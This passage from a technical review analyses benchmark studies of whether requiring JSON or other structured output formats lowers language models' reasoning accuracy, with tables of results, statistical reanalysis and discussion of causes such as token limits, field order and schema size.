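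A lenient reader is better for measuring reasoning, since "e-S-S-E" shows that the model found the right letters. When Tam and colleagues checked their approach, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with human readers on 97.7% of 300 replies, and Claude agreed well with GPT-4 Turbo. But the comparison is fair only if JSON answers were read as leniently, and their description does not make clear whether they were.

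For his rerun, Kurt rewrote the last-letter prompts. The original worked example had two names although every question had four, so he used an example with four. For JSON, he also described the task more fully and showed the exact fields. The enforced versions limited the reasoning to 250 characters.

| Llama 3 8B, last letters | Nothing enforced | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text prompt | 66% | 68% |
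| JSON prompt | 73% | 77% |

In his summary, Kurt gives the last-letter results as 73% "unstructured" and 77% "structured", alongside 77% and 78% for GSM8K and 41% and 44% for shuffled objects. But the 73% comes from the JSON prompt without enforcement, so the last-letter comparison shows that enforcing JSON did no harm once the prompt had asked for it. It doesn't compare JSON with free text. The four-point difference is also only six of 150 questions, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so it only weakly supports Kurt's claim that structured generation improves performance.

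Tam and colleagues answered that Kurt had picked a weak free-text baseline. The replies he examined came from a prompt that included the faulty two-name example and scored 57.3%. The same prompt scored 78.0% without an example, one or two more correct answers than Kurt's best JSON result. Averaged over all nine prompts, free text scored 70.1% without an example and 44.6% with it. Tam and colleagues' main comparison of free text with JSON instructions used no examples, so the faulty one can't explain the drops there.

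Llama's best scores in the two formats were therefore nearly equal. Tam and colleagues maintain that JSON scores are still lower when averaged over different prompts. Both findings can be true, which would mean that JSON needs a more careful prompt to do as well as the other format.

### Castillo's reanalysis

Dylan Castillo read both sides and reran the reasoning tasks. He found that structured outputs lowered GPT-4o mini's performance on some tasks. He then tested Gemini 1.5 Flash in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs* (December 2024).

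His first Gemini runs showed double-digit losses with an enforced schema, because Google's software sorted the fields alphabetically. Castillo renamed "answer" to "solution", which comes after "reasoning" in the alphabet, and the losses largely disappeared. These are his scores without worked examples:

| Task | Free text | JSON, schema in the prompt | JSON, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.7 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
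| Last letters | 82.7 | 80.0 | 81.3 |
| Shuffled objects | 97.2 | 92.3 | 86.2 |

In the original study, Gemini scored 0.7% on the last-letter task with JSON. Castillo's prompts were also better overall. With them, the free-text score on shuffled objects rose from 58.2% to 97.2%, a much larger change than any he found between formats. The original task descriptions were confusing; two of the three contained the phrase "one of these four choice" followed by seven letters.

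Castillo agrees with Kurt if "structured output" includes JSON that is only requested in the prompt. In six comparisons, three without worked examples and three with them, free text and requested JSON each scored higher in three. He agrees with Tam and colleagues if the term means only constrained decoding, which scored lower than free text in five of six comparisons.

Four of those six differences were under 1.5 points. The evidence for a real loss is from the shuffled objects task, where scores with enforcement were 11.0 points lower without examples and 7.7 points lower with three. The percentages are consistent with a set of 246 questions. With that many, the 95% interval for the 11.0-point gap would be about 6 to 16 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The cause is less clear because, in the enforced version, Castillo gave the schema to the software instead of putting it in the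 prompt. Gemini may therefore have had less information about what to write, as well as fewer tokens to choose from.

### Which drops remain

| Drop from free text in the original study | Likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, last letters, JSON mode: 65 → 1 | Answer field first | 81% after Castillo renamed the field, with a better prompt |
| GPT-3.5, last letters, JSON mode: 57 → 2 | Answer field first | All replies had this order |
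| Llama 3, last letters, JSON mode: 70 → 8 | Prompt without JSON or fields | 77% with Kurt's prompt |
| Claude 3 Haiku, GSM8K, instruction: 87 → 23 | Mostly malformed JSON | A program couldn't read 60% of outputs |
| Llama 3, GSM8K, instruction: 75 → 49 | Partly malformed JSON | A program couldn't read 23% of outputs |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K, instruction: 77 → 49 | Unclear | Almost all outputs were readable |

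Another test by Tam and colleagues helps explain the three GSM8K drops. They asked for JSON without specifying any fields. Claude 3 Haiku then scored 87.0%, slightly above its free-text score, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.7%, about one point below its own. For these two models, the particular fields caused the drops, rather than JSON itself. Llama 3 scored 64.7%, still about 10 points below its free-text score. If the researchers counted unreadable outputs as wrong, about 63% of Llama's readable outputs in the prescribed format were right, which suggests a similar loss even without malformed JSON. With JSON mode, which prevents malformed output, Llama scored 65.4%.

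Llama's remaining loss may depend on the prompt. With Kurt's prompt and an enforced format, Llama scored 78% on GSM8K, above the original study's free-text score of 74.7%. However, Kurt's changes to the prompt could have raised the free-text score too.

GPT-3.5 Turbo may have scored lower in JSON because its reasoning was shorter. The study lists the cost of each model's output, which rises with length. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's output cost 16 cents per thousand questions in free text and 12 cents in JSON, so it wrote roughly a quarter less in JSON. The same pattern holds for YAML, which cost 14 cents and scored 73.9%, and XML, which cost 12 cents and scored 45.1%. Four formats on one model are too few to establish a cause, and Claude 3 Haiku wrote more in JSON than in free text. Prompt wording also mattered a great deal, since GPT-3.5's JSON scores had a standard deviation of 12 points across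 the nine prompts, compared with about 3 for free text.

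## Experiments that keep the content fixed and change only the format

Tam and colleagues' schema had only two fields, but the reasoning schemas that developers use often ask for much more. Comparing a long schema with "think step by step" therefore changes what the model has to write about as well as the format. Adding a prose prompt that asks for the same content as the JSON prompt splits the total effect into two parts:

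$$\text{JSON} - \text{CoT} = \underbrace{(\text{prose} - \text{CoT})}_{\text{extra content}} + \underbrace{(\text{JSON} - \text{prose})}_{\text{format}}$$

Each term is an accuracy on the same questions, and CoT stands for free-form chain-of-thought. The token limit must also be high enough for both detailed versions to finish, because the same content usually takes more tokens in JSON.

### A prose control on hard mathematics

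Fan compared a one-line chain-of-thought prompt, a JSON prompt and a prose control. The JSON prompt (1,774 characters) asked the model to restate and classify the problem, list known and unknown values, plan an approach, work through checked steps and verify the result. No software enforced the JSON format. The prose control (1,280 characters) asked for the same analysis under plain headings.

The main test used 100 problems with numerical answers from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. These are the average scores over three runs, in percent:

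| Model | Chain-of-thought | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | not given | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku scored 28.2 points lower with JSON than with detailed prose, and GPT-4o mini scored 19.3 points lower. Both gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. Sonnet scored about the same with all three prompts. XML gave a similar pattern, so the losses are not specific to JSON. On the much easier GSM8K problems, no format changed any model's score significantly.

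Detailed prose also scored about 8 points below chain-of-thought for both Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so asking for more analysis can lower accuracy even without JSON. But much of that analysis, such as estimating the problem's difficulty or giving a unit for every value, was unlikely to help with competition mathematics. The result is weak evidence about queries that a designer writes to prevent a known failure.

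### Answers that ran out of room

JSON repeats its keys at every step. For a simple problem about selling eggs, one step in Fan's schema might look like this:

```json
{
  "step_number": 1,
  "description": "Find how many eggs are left to sell",
  "operation": "16 - 3 - 4",
  "inputs": ["16", "3", "4"],
  "result": "9",
  "unit": "eggs",
  "verification": "9 is less than 16"
}
```

In prose, the same step could be "Eggs left to sell: 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, which is less than 16," and the difference adds up over a long solution.

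The models could write at most 2,048 tokens, and this limit cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON answers. Of those 49 answers, 45 were wrong. Haiku's score of 52.5% implies about 47 wrong answers in total, so nearly all of its errors were answers it never finished. Fan reports no parse failures, but the JSON could still have been incomplete, because the scoring program took the last number in the output when it couldn't read an answer field.

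With more room, most of Haiku's loss disappeared:

| Token limit | Haiku's JSON score | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 52.5% | 49% |
| 4,096 | 81.7% | 9% |
| 8,192 | 84.0% | 2% |

At the highest limit, JSON scored only 4.7 points below chain-of-thought, a gap that could be due to chance with 100 problems. JSON also scored 3.3 points above the original result for detailed prose. Fan didn't rerun the prose prompt with a higher limit or report how many prose answers the limit cut off, so the 28-point gap between prose and JSON doesn't measure the effect of the format itself.

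Of 35 problems that Haiku solved with chain-of-thought but not with JSON, Fan classified 20 as omitted reasoning and suggested that the model stopped its derivation early to fill in fields. But the limit cut off nearly all of Haiku's wrong answers, so it probably explains most of these 20 too.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* shows how much a token limit can affect accuracy. Qwen3-8B, an open model, scored 51.6% on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens and 93.2% with 1,024, when nothing else changed. A token limit also nearly distorted the book's own test of JSON. The free-text score first came out at 27.2%, although the model normally scores about 92%. The researcher had left the model's reasoning phase on, and the long reasoning used up the limit before the model reached an answer.

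The GPT-4o mini results are better evidence that the JSON format can hurt performance. The limit cut off none of the model's JSON answers, and raising the limit to 8,192 tokens increased the score only from 34% to 36%. The model scored 19 points lower with JSON than with detailed prose. This is the clearest loss from format in the study, though GPT-4o mini is a small model released in 2024.

Sonnet's apparent immunity is less certain than the table suggests. In a later rerun, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% with the full JSON schema, compared with 93% in the original batch, while its scores with smaller schemas and with chain-of-thought stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider served the model, rather than to the format, and keeps the original figure. But if that change lowered only the full-schema score, Sonnet did have a format penalty of about 30 points under the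 new conditions.

One possible explanation is that Sonnet had started to write longer answers. In the original tests, on problems that both models solved with chain-of-thought, Sonnet typically used 94 tokens and Haiku 665. Sonnet's brevity would explain why only 5% of its JSON answers reached the limit. If its answers grew longer, those using the largest schema would be the first to reach it. Fan doesn't report what share of answers were cut off in the rerun, so this explanation is a guess.

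### From one answer field to a full schema

Fan also varied the size of the schema on the same mathematics problems. The smallest schema had only an answer field. The light one put an open reasoning field before the answer, much like Tam and colleagues' schema. The medium one had an approach, a list of calculations with results, and an answer. The full one was the 1,774-character prompt.

| Model | Chain-of-thought | Answer only | Light | Medium | Full |
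|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 (rerun: 60 and 63) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

With the light schema, which is JSON with one open field for reasoning, every model scored within a point of its chain-of-thought result or above it. The JSON syntax therefore lowered scores little or not at all, even on hard problems.

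Scores fell as the schema grew for all three models other than Sonnet. Fan attributes this to formatting competing with the problem for the model's capacity. But the larger schemas also required more content, and there was no prose version at each size for comparison. Haiku's drop at the largest schema came mostly from the token limit. GPT-4o mini lost 11 points between the light and medium schemas, although the medium schema adds little syntax. The cause could be less room to explain, since the medium schema has fields for calculations and numerical results but no open field for explaining each step.

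GPT-4o's answer-only score of 17.0% is what one would expect without any working. Haiku's 89.7% is hard to believe for bare answers to competition problems, so Haiku probably wrote its working outside the JSON.

Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, found a large benefit from a reasoning field in a different kind of task. Models sorted 48 short workplace messages by the structure of their argument, using category names that Lin invented so that they would not hint at the categories' meanings. Adding a reasoning field before the label raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points in all five configurations reported. Haiku 4.5 rose from 53.8% to 77.5%. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 81.7% to 99.2% with its built-in reasoning phase already on, so the visible field provided a benefit that the hidden reasoning had not.

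Lin also moved identical category definitions between the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the schema's field descriptions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 11 to 13 points lower when the definitions were in the schema, while most other configurations scored about the same either way. A fair comparison of formats should therefore keep both the content and the placement of the instructions the same.

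### Reasoning before the JSON, and forced function calls

If formatting competes with reasoning, a model should do better when it solves the problem first. Fan tested this by telling models to reason in ordinary text and then restate the solution as JSON in the same reply:

| Model | Chain-of-thought | Full JSON from the start | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
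| Haiku 4.5 | 89.0 | 54.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 42.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6 | 37.4 | 56.7 |

Delaying the JSON recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. But the delayed version also used a much smaller schema, with a restatement of the problem, a list of steps and an answer. Haiku scored 86.0% when it directly filled in the medium schema, which is similarly small, so the delay may have contributed nothing for that model. GPT-4o mini scored only 47.1% with the medium schema, about 10 points below its delayed score, so the delay probably helped it, although the scores come from separate batches.

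GPT-4o mini scored 60% with chain-of-thought, 51% in JSON mode with no prescribed schema, 34% with the full schema and 10% when it had to call a function. Forced calls left no room for reasoning before the arguments, and the output was less than half as long as with chain-of-thought. When the call was optional, the model used the function for only eight of the 100 problems and scored 57%. The 10% score therefore seems to reflect the missing room for reasoning rather than an inability to solve the problems.

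### Law, physics and a stronger model

Fan also tested the models outside mathematics, with single runs. Haiku scored 15 points higher with JSON on 100 law questions and 13 points lower on 100 physics questions. The JSON version included a field for analysing each answer option. Fan suggests that this helps in law, where the options can be weighed one at a time, and hinders in physics, where each step of a derivation depends on the last. The explanation is plausible, but each difference has a margin of error of up to 14 points. Fan also didn't test a prose prompt that asked for the same analysis, so the law gain could come from the request for analysis rather than the JSON.

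Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the study, scored 96.2% with chain-of-thought and 91.0% with JSON on 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It solved ten problems only with chain-of-thought and three only with JSON. On 198 graduate-level science questions, JSON scored 4.0 points lower. Neither difference is statistically significant alone. The combined difference is significant (p = 0.024), but Fan decided to combine the two tests after seeing the results. It is no longer significant when a third test is added, in which the formats tied on 500 much harder problems.

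*The Format Tax* found that most recent closed models lose little or nothing. Fan uses these results to qualify that finding, arguing that the tests were too easy for those models. The results support this only weakly. With Opus's built-in reasoning phase on, the AIME gap narrowed to 2.3 points, which is also compatible with no effect.

### Plans in prose and plans in JSON

Gunasekara and Ratnayake compared formats with much larger open models, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Their method, iSelf-Discover, adapts Self-Discover so that the model writes a new plan for every problem instead of one for each type of task. The plan is either a JSON object with keys to fill in or ordinary prose. Both versions start from Self-Discover's list of general advice, but the model writes each plan separately, so their content is similar but not identical.

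| Test | Llama, JSON | Llama, prose | Mistral, JSON | Mistral, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MATH problems | 63.5 | 75.5 | 67.5 | 76.5 |
| 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks | 85.1 | 87.3 | 83.1 | 85.6 |
| Choosing which story character to help (T4D) | 73.2 | 78.9 | 76.1 | 82.1 |

Prose scored higher in every comparison. The gap was largest on MATH, at 12 points for Llama and 9 for Mistral. If the two sets of answers were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 3 to 21 points for Llama and 0 to 18 for Mistral. The gaps elsewhere were smaller overall but could still be large on individual tasks. On counting objects, for example, Llama scored 86.0% with JSON and 97.2% with prose.

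The JSON plans put the reasoning before the answer, so the order of fields doesn't explain the loss. Gunasekara and Ratnayake don't report how many JSON answers were malformed or incomplete, so either problem could explain part of the loss. They also didn't test plain chain-of-thought, so it's unclear whether a prose plan was better than no plan.

The best T4D scores, however, came from JSON. When the model wrote a single JSON plan from ten sample problems and used it for every story, Llama scored 100.0% and Mistral 96.6%. Prose plans, even with five sample problems for guidance, reached only 86.4% and 88.3%. T4D's stories are very similar, so one good set of questions suits them all, while a plan written for each story can miss something. This supports choosing the right questions in advance, as ARQ does. It doesn't show that JSON was necessary, because Gunasekara and Ratnayake never tested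 a prose plan reused across all the stories.

### No effect in 43 of 48 "scenarios"

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about GPT-4o. They compared free text with JSON, XML and YAML on eight tasks. In every format, they asked the model for its reasoning steps and then its final answer. To check that the results didn't depend on one wording, they repeated each comparison with the model in five roles, such as a chef or a detective, and combined the results.

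They report that format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. Their table of results contains only 24 pairs of task and format, eight tasks in three formats. The total reaches 48 because they classify each pair twice, once at a significance threshold of 0.05 and once at 0.1. The five exceptions come from three pairs:

| Pair | Free text | Required format | p | Times counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
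| Shuffled objects, JSON | 99.2 | 96.5 | 0.030 | 2 |
| Last letters, YAML | 94.0 | 97.7 | 0.039 | 2 |
| Whether code compiles, YAML | 83.1 | 79.1 | 0.051 | 1 |

Format had a significant effect on two of 24 pairs at the stricter threshold and three at the looser one. If format never mattered, chance alone would still produce about one false positive at the stricter threshold and two at the looser one. The three significant results are therefore weak evidence of an effect, particularly as one of them is an improvement.

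The lack of a significant difference in the other 21 pairs doesn't show that the formats perform equally well. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference, and in a small test even a large difference may not be significant. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. For example, one of the eight tasks had only 40 questions, about running mobile networks. GPT-4o scored 25.0% in free text and 33.0% in JSON, and the 8-point difference was not significant (p = 0.179).

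Researchers can support a claim of equality with an equivalence test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes the standard version, in which researchers choose in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then test whether the true difference is smaller than that margin in both directions. In practice, the whole 90% interval for the difference has to fall inside the margin.

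The published scores allow a rough version of this for JSON:

| Task | Questions | Free text | JSON | 90% interval for JSON minus free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 200 | 95.4 | 95.1 | −3.8 to 3.2 |
| Checking facts about bank customers | 1,782 | 69.3 | 70.0 | −1.8 to 3.2 |
| Whether code compiles | 200 | 83.1 | 82.6 | −6.7 to 5.7 |
| Running mobile networks | 40 | 25.0 | 33.0 | −8.6 to 24.6 |

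With a margin of 5 points, the first two tasks would pass and the last two would fail. These intervals treat the scores in each row as two independent samples, but every question appears in both formats and in several roles, so the full data could give narrower intervals. For GPT-4o, the study gives good evidence that a two-field format makes little difference on some tasks, but it leaves the question open on others.

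The team also had GPT-4o return JSON through function calling. It scored 96.0% on GSM8K, slightly above its free-text score. The function's first parameter was an open field for reasoning, so a model can still work through a problem within a function call.

Results for other models were less uniform. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3 on three of the tasks. GPT-4.1's score on shuffled objects fell from 98.5% in free text to 85.9% in JSON, a clearly significant drop. None of o3's nine pairs showed a significant effect, as one would expect from a model that reasons before its visible output. But o3 scored 98.8% to 100% on shuffled objects in every format, which left almost no room for a difference, and another of its three tasks had only 40 questions.

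### How the results fit together

Schema size explains much of the apparent conflict between Fan's results and those of Yuan and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues used two fields, and Fan's equivalent light schema caused no measurable loss either. Fan's large losses came from a schema with about 25 fields, several of which the model had to repeat for every value or step. ARQ's schema for judging rules has about a dozen fields per rule, which makes it closer in size to the large one. But it requires short checks rather than long derivations, so the mathematics results don't predict whether it would reduce accuracy.

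The type of task also matters. Llama 405B and Mistral Large lost 9 to 12 points with JSON plans on MATH but only about 2 on BIG-Bench Hard. Fan also found larger losses on competition mathematics than on grade-school problems, and says losses appear when a task is difficult enough to push a model near its limits. But GPT-4o did no worse in JSON on one set of financial inferences, even though it judged fewer than half of them correctly. Meanwhile, GPT-4o mini lost 24 points in one run on shuffled objects, where it scored 90% with chain-of-thought, and GPT-4.1 lost 13 points on the same kind of task. Each swap in such a task is easy to follow, but one mistake makes the final answer wrong. The number of steps that depend on each other may therefore predict the loss better than difficulty.

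Differences between models are harder to explain. Fan found a statistical link between a model's accuracy on other hard tests and how well its accuracy holds up when it uses JSON. But Haiku and Sonnet, which had nearly the same accuracy on MATH with chain-of-thought, scored very differently with the full schema, mostly because Haiku wrote longer answers. GPT-4.1, though newer than GPT-4o, lost more accuracy on shuffled objects.

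The effect of a format can vary with the prompt, even for the same model. When Yuan and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for JSON on GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 60.3%, counting only questions for which it produced valid output. XML with the same two fields caused no loss. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asking the same model for JSON on the same benchmark lowered its accuracy by only 3.4 points, and two other models improved by 4 to 6 points. A format penalty therefore depends on the combination of model, prompt and task, and a developer would have to measure it on the combination they plan to use.

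## Experiments that let the model reason before it formats

If a required format lowers accuracy by interfering with reasoning, a model should do better when it finishes reasoning before the format takes effect. Fan's delayed-JSON test was consistent with this, but its delayed version also used a smaller schema. Other researchers have tried converting a free-text answer in a second call, switching from free text to constrained output within one call, and using a built-in reasoning phase. Each of these methods usually recovers at least part of the lost accuracy, although converting an answer to JSON can introduce new errors.

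### The instruction and the decoder, measured separately

The largest of these experiments is *The Format Tax*, in which researchers at the University of California, San Diego tested JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX (a markup language for scientific documents) on ten models. Six had 3 to 32 billion parameters and were open-weight (anyone can download and run them), and four were small or inexpensive commercial models. The reasoning tasks were 500 mathematics problems (MATH), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), in which the model uses clues to work out which attributes belong together.

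The schema had only two fields in every format. In JSON, an output might look like this:

```json
{
  "reasoning": "Two angles are 50 and 60 degrees, so the third is 180 - 110 = 70.",
  "answer": "70"
}
```

No field asks a task-specific question, so the results bear on syntax and enforcement, not on reasoning queries like ARQ's.

For the free-text baseline, the prompt contained only the task. Other prompts added a description of the format, two worked examples, or both. The researchers ran each of these prompts with and without constrained decoding, which splits the format penalty in two:

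$$\text{free} - \text{enforced} = \underbrace{(\text{free} - \text{requested})}_{\text{instruction}} + \underbrace{(\text{requested} - \text{enforced})}_{\text{constrained decoding}}$$

For the open models, the instruction cost 3.9 points on average and constrained decoding another 1.6. Those figures cover all four formats. Averaging the published JSON scores alone gives 5.1 and 2.1 points, and constrained decoding accounts for a larger share on mathematics:

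| Model | MATH, free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 84.4 | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.0 | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4 | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.5 | −6.3 | −9.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 67.4 | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7 | −1.0 | −0.9 |

The open models provide 144 comparisons between a format and free text, with enforced and unenforced versions of each format counted separately. The researchers used McNemar's test, which considers only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong. They found 76 statistically significant differences, and in 72 of these the format scored lower than free text. Forty of these losses were on MATH, 26 on the puzzles and only six on the science questions, where the smaller number of questions makes a loss harder to detect. If formats had no effect, chance would produce about seven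 significant results, so the evidence for a loss is strong. However, the comparisons overlap because each model answered each question only once in free text, and one unlucky run would distort all eight comparisons that depend on it.

A further analysis covered the prompt that included both the description and the examples. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect. In 36 of these, the effect appeared even when the prompt only requested the format, and in the other three it appeared only when the format was enforced.

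Developers mainly use constrained decoding to get valid outputs, and it raised their share from 56% to 92%. Accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% in free text. These accuracy figures count correct answers even in malformed outputs, so a developer whose program rejects malformed outputs would gain overall from constrained decoding.

### A second call or a reasoning phase

In the two-pass version of the experiment, the first call contained only the task, and the second put the answer into the required format. Compared with requesting the format directly, this method raised accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 combinations and lowered it significantly in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Turning on the models' reasoning phase raised accuracy in 43 combinations and lowered it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points.

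The second result mixes two effects, because a reasoning phase also improves free-text answers. It raised Qwen3 8B's free-text score on MATH from 84.0% to 91.9%. To isolate the format penalty, the reasoning-phase columns in the table below show the change from free text that also followed a reasoning phase. All figures are in percentage points, averaged over the four formats.

| Model | MATH, one pass | MATH, two-pass | MATH, reasoning phase | Puzzles, one pass | Puzzles, two-pass | Puzzles, reasoning phase |
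|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | −7 | +2 | 0 | −7 | +1 | +1 |
| Qwen3 8B | −8 | −1 | +1 | −11 | +1 | +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −5 | +3 | −2 | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −7 | +1 | 0 | −4 | +2 | −1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −10 | 0 | −3 | −6 | +1 | −1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −6 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +5 | +8 |

Both approaches removed most of the penalty. The two-pass scores are often slightly higher than the free-text scores, perhaps because the second call can produce an answer when the first reply had no clear one.

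Eight of the 11 combinations that got worse with a reasoning phase were on the puzzles. The format probably wasn't the cause, since OLMo 3 7B's free-text score on the puzzles also fell with the reasoning phase, from 69.3% to 51.7%, and the larger OLMo model's fell from 72.9% to 69.3%. These models may have used up the 8,192-token limit on long reasoning before they reached an answer.

A reasoning phase didn't help with writing. When the researchers asked GPT-5 nano for essays and other texts in LaTeX, a judge model's quality score fell by 4.8 points without the phase and by 7.9 with it. Two-pass generation cut the loss to between one and two points. Removing the markup before judging made little difference, so the prose itself was worse. The reasoning phase probably didn't help because a model can finish a calculation before it starts formatting, but still has to compose its prose inside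 the format. The same could apply to customer-service replies, which ARQ's message generator writes inside a JSON field, though these results are for LaTeX.

### Newer commercial models and the logic puzzles

Among the commercial models, the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points on average when the prompt requested a format, while the newer GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast gained 1.2 to 2.5 points. With JSON enforced, the three newer models' changes on the three tasks ranged from −2.0 to +7.6 points. These results may not carry over to other schemas, since Haiku 4.5 lost a lot of accuracy with Fan's 25-field schema, mostly because it ran out of tokens.

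Training for a particular format may explain part of the newer models' resistance. GPT-5.4 nano did well with enforced JSON, but its MATH score fell by 59 points with enforced XML. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra, and stopped. GPT-5 nano did not have this problem with the same prompt. The San Diego researchers suspect that the newer model's training covered structured output only in JSON, but they can't check because the model is closed.

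The biggest gains from structure came on the logic puzzles. GPT-5.4 nano scored 65.4% in free text and 13.5 points more when the prompt requested JSON. For each of two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok, the researchers read 100 puzzles that the model had solved only in a structured format. The free-text failures were mostly reasoning errors, not misread answers. The researchers think the template helps the model apply the clues more reliably. XML, Markdown and LaTeX also helped GPT-5.4 nano, by 7 to 13 points, so a required place for reasoning is a more likely cause than JSON's syntax.

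Two open models had more specific problems with free text. Nemotron tended to fill in a table before working through the clues, whereas JSON made it reason first. OLMo 3.1 32B guessed without showing any reasoning in 16% of its free-text replies, and most of its apparent gains from JSON disappeared when the researchers excluded those replies. A mandatory reasoning field can therefore prevent a hasty answer, but a firmer instruction to reason in prose might do so too.

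### Switching to constrained output partway through

CRANE, a method from Banerjee and colleagues, avoids the second call that two-pass generation requires by turning the grammar constraint on and off during one output. The prompt includes an instruction to put every formula between the markers << and >>, along with worked examples. The software lets the model write freely until << appears, then blocks every token that would break the grammar for formulas. After >>, it lets the model write freely again.

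One of their problems concerns a man who hires a vehicle from *start* to *end*. He gets *free* hours at no charge, pays *first* for the first paid hour, and pays *mult* times as much for each later hour. The answer must be a formula. With shortened variable names and wording, CRANE's output runs:

```
free         The hire lasts
constrained  <<int(end - start)>>
free         hours. The paid hours are
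constrained  <<int(end - start) - free>>
free         so the answer is
constrained  <<first + (int(end - start) - free - 1) * mult * first>>
```

This is correct. With ordinary chain-of-thought, the model found the same approach but converted the times to seconds with a function that the grammar doesn't allow. When the constraint applied from the first token, the model wrote a valid formula, but it wrongly charged for the free hours.

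Banerjee and colleagues tested nine open models on problems of this kind. Averaging their published scores gives:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Free text, no reasoning | 27.0% |
| Constrained from the start, no reasoning | 28.3% |
| Free-form chain-of-thought | 31.6% |
| CRANE | 36.7% |

The first two rows suggest that the constraint hurt only by leaving the model no room to reason. CRANE beat chain-of-thought for all nine models, by 2 to 10 points. The scores are whole numbers, which suggests a test of about 100 problems. That is too few to establish a gain for any one model, but the agreement across models is convincing.

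In the second test, three models translated 203 reasoning problems into formal logic. They averaged 39.9% with CRANE, 35.0% with the grammar enforced throughout, and 29.2% with free-form chain-of-thought, which scored lowest because the logic program rejected many of the free-text translations as malformed. Neither test used JSON, and in both the notation was part of the task, which favours any method that prevents notation errors.

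Nguyen and colleagues applied a simpler switch to JSON in *Thinking Before Constraining*. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger, such as an opening brace or the token that would end the output. The software then forces it to complete a JSON object with one field, "final_answer". The team tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on Tam and colleagues' seven tasks, using the same prompts, and compared the results with the 2024 study's two-pass scores. The switch scored higher in 13 of 14 comparisons. On GSM8K, for example, Llama scored 77.9% with the switch and 74.7% with two passes.

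The headline gain of 27 points comes from Gemma, whose score on the diagnosis task DDXPlus rose from 22.9% to 50.1%. The gain is much less impressive than it looks because the two-pass baseline on that task was faulty. The converting model often put the diagnosis in a sentence that the scoring program couldn't match. Nguyen and colleagues checked this for Llama, which scored 12% with two passes. The correct diagnosis appeared in 49.1% of the converted outputs, well above the 30% that Llama scored with the switch.

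Switching can also fail in ways that two-pass generation avoids. If the model writes an opening brace in the middle of a calculation, the software forces it to give an answer before it has one. Nguyen and colleagues blame these early switches for a large loss on GSM8K, where the small model Qwen3 1.7B scored 59.0% with the switch and 73.8% with two passes. Triggering the switch only on the end-of-output token would prevent them.

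Even when the switch comes at the right moment, the model can miscopy its answer. In one case, its reasoning gave a pension of $52,500, but it wrote "52" in the field.

### Drafting first, and the dispute over the decoder

Reddy and colleagues combined two passes with constrained decoding. The model first writes an unconstrained draft. It then writes the formatted answer with the question and draft in its context, while the software enforces the schema. With the solution already written out, the tokens that JSON requires become more probable, so blocking the others changes the model's probabilities less. In Qwen2.5 7B, valid tokens received an average of 80% of the probability without a draft and 92% with one.

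| Model | GSM8K, enforced JSON | GSM8K, with draft | MATH, enforced JSON | MATH, with draft | MATH, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2 | 39.0 | 6.0 | 19.8 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.4 | 73.9 | 15.0 | 38.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.6 | 91.3 | 43.6 | 52.8 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.4 | 95.2 | 47.6 | 58.6 | 76.0 |

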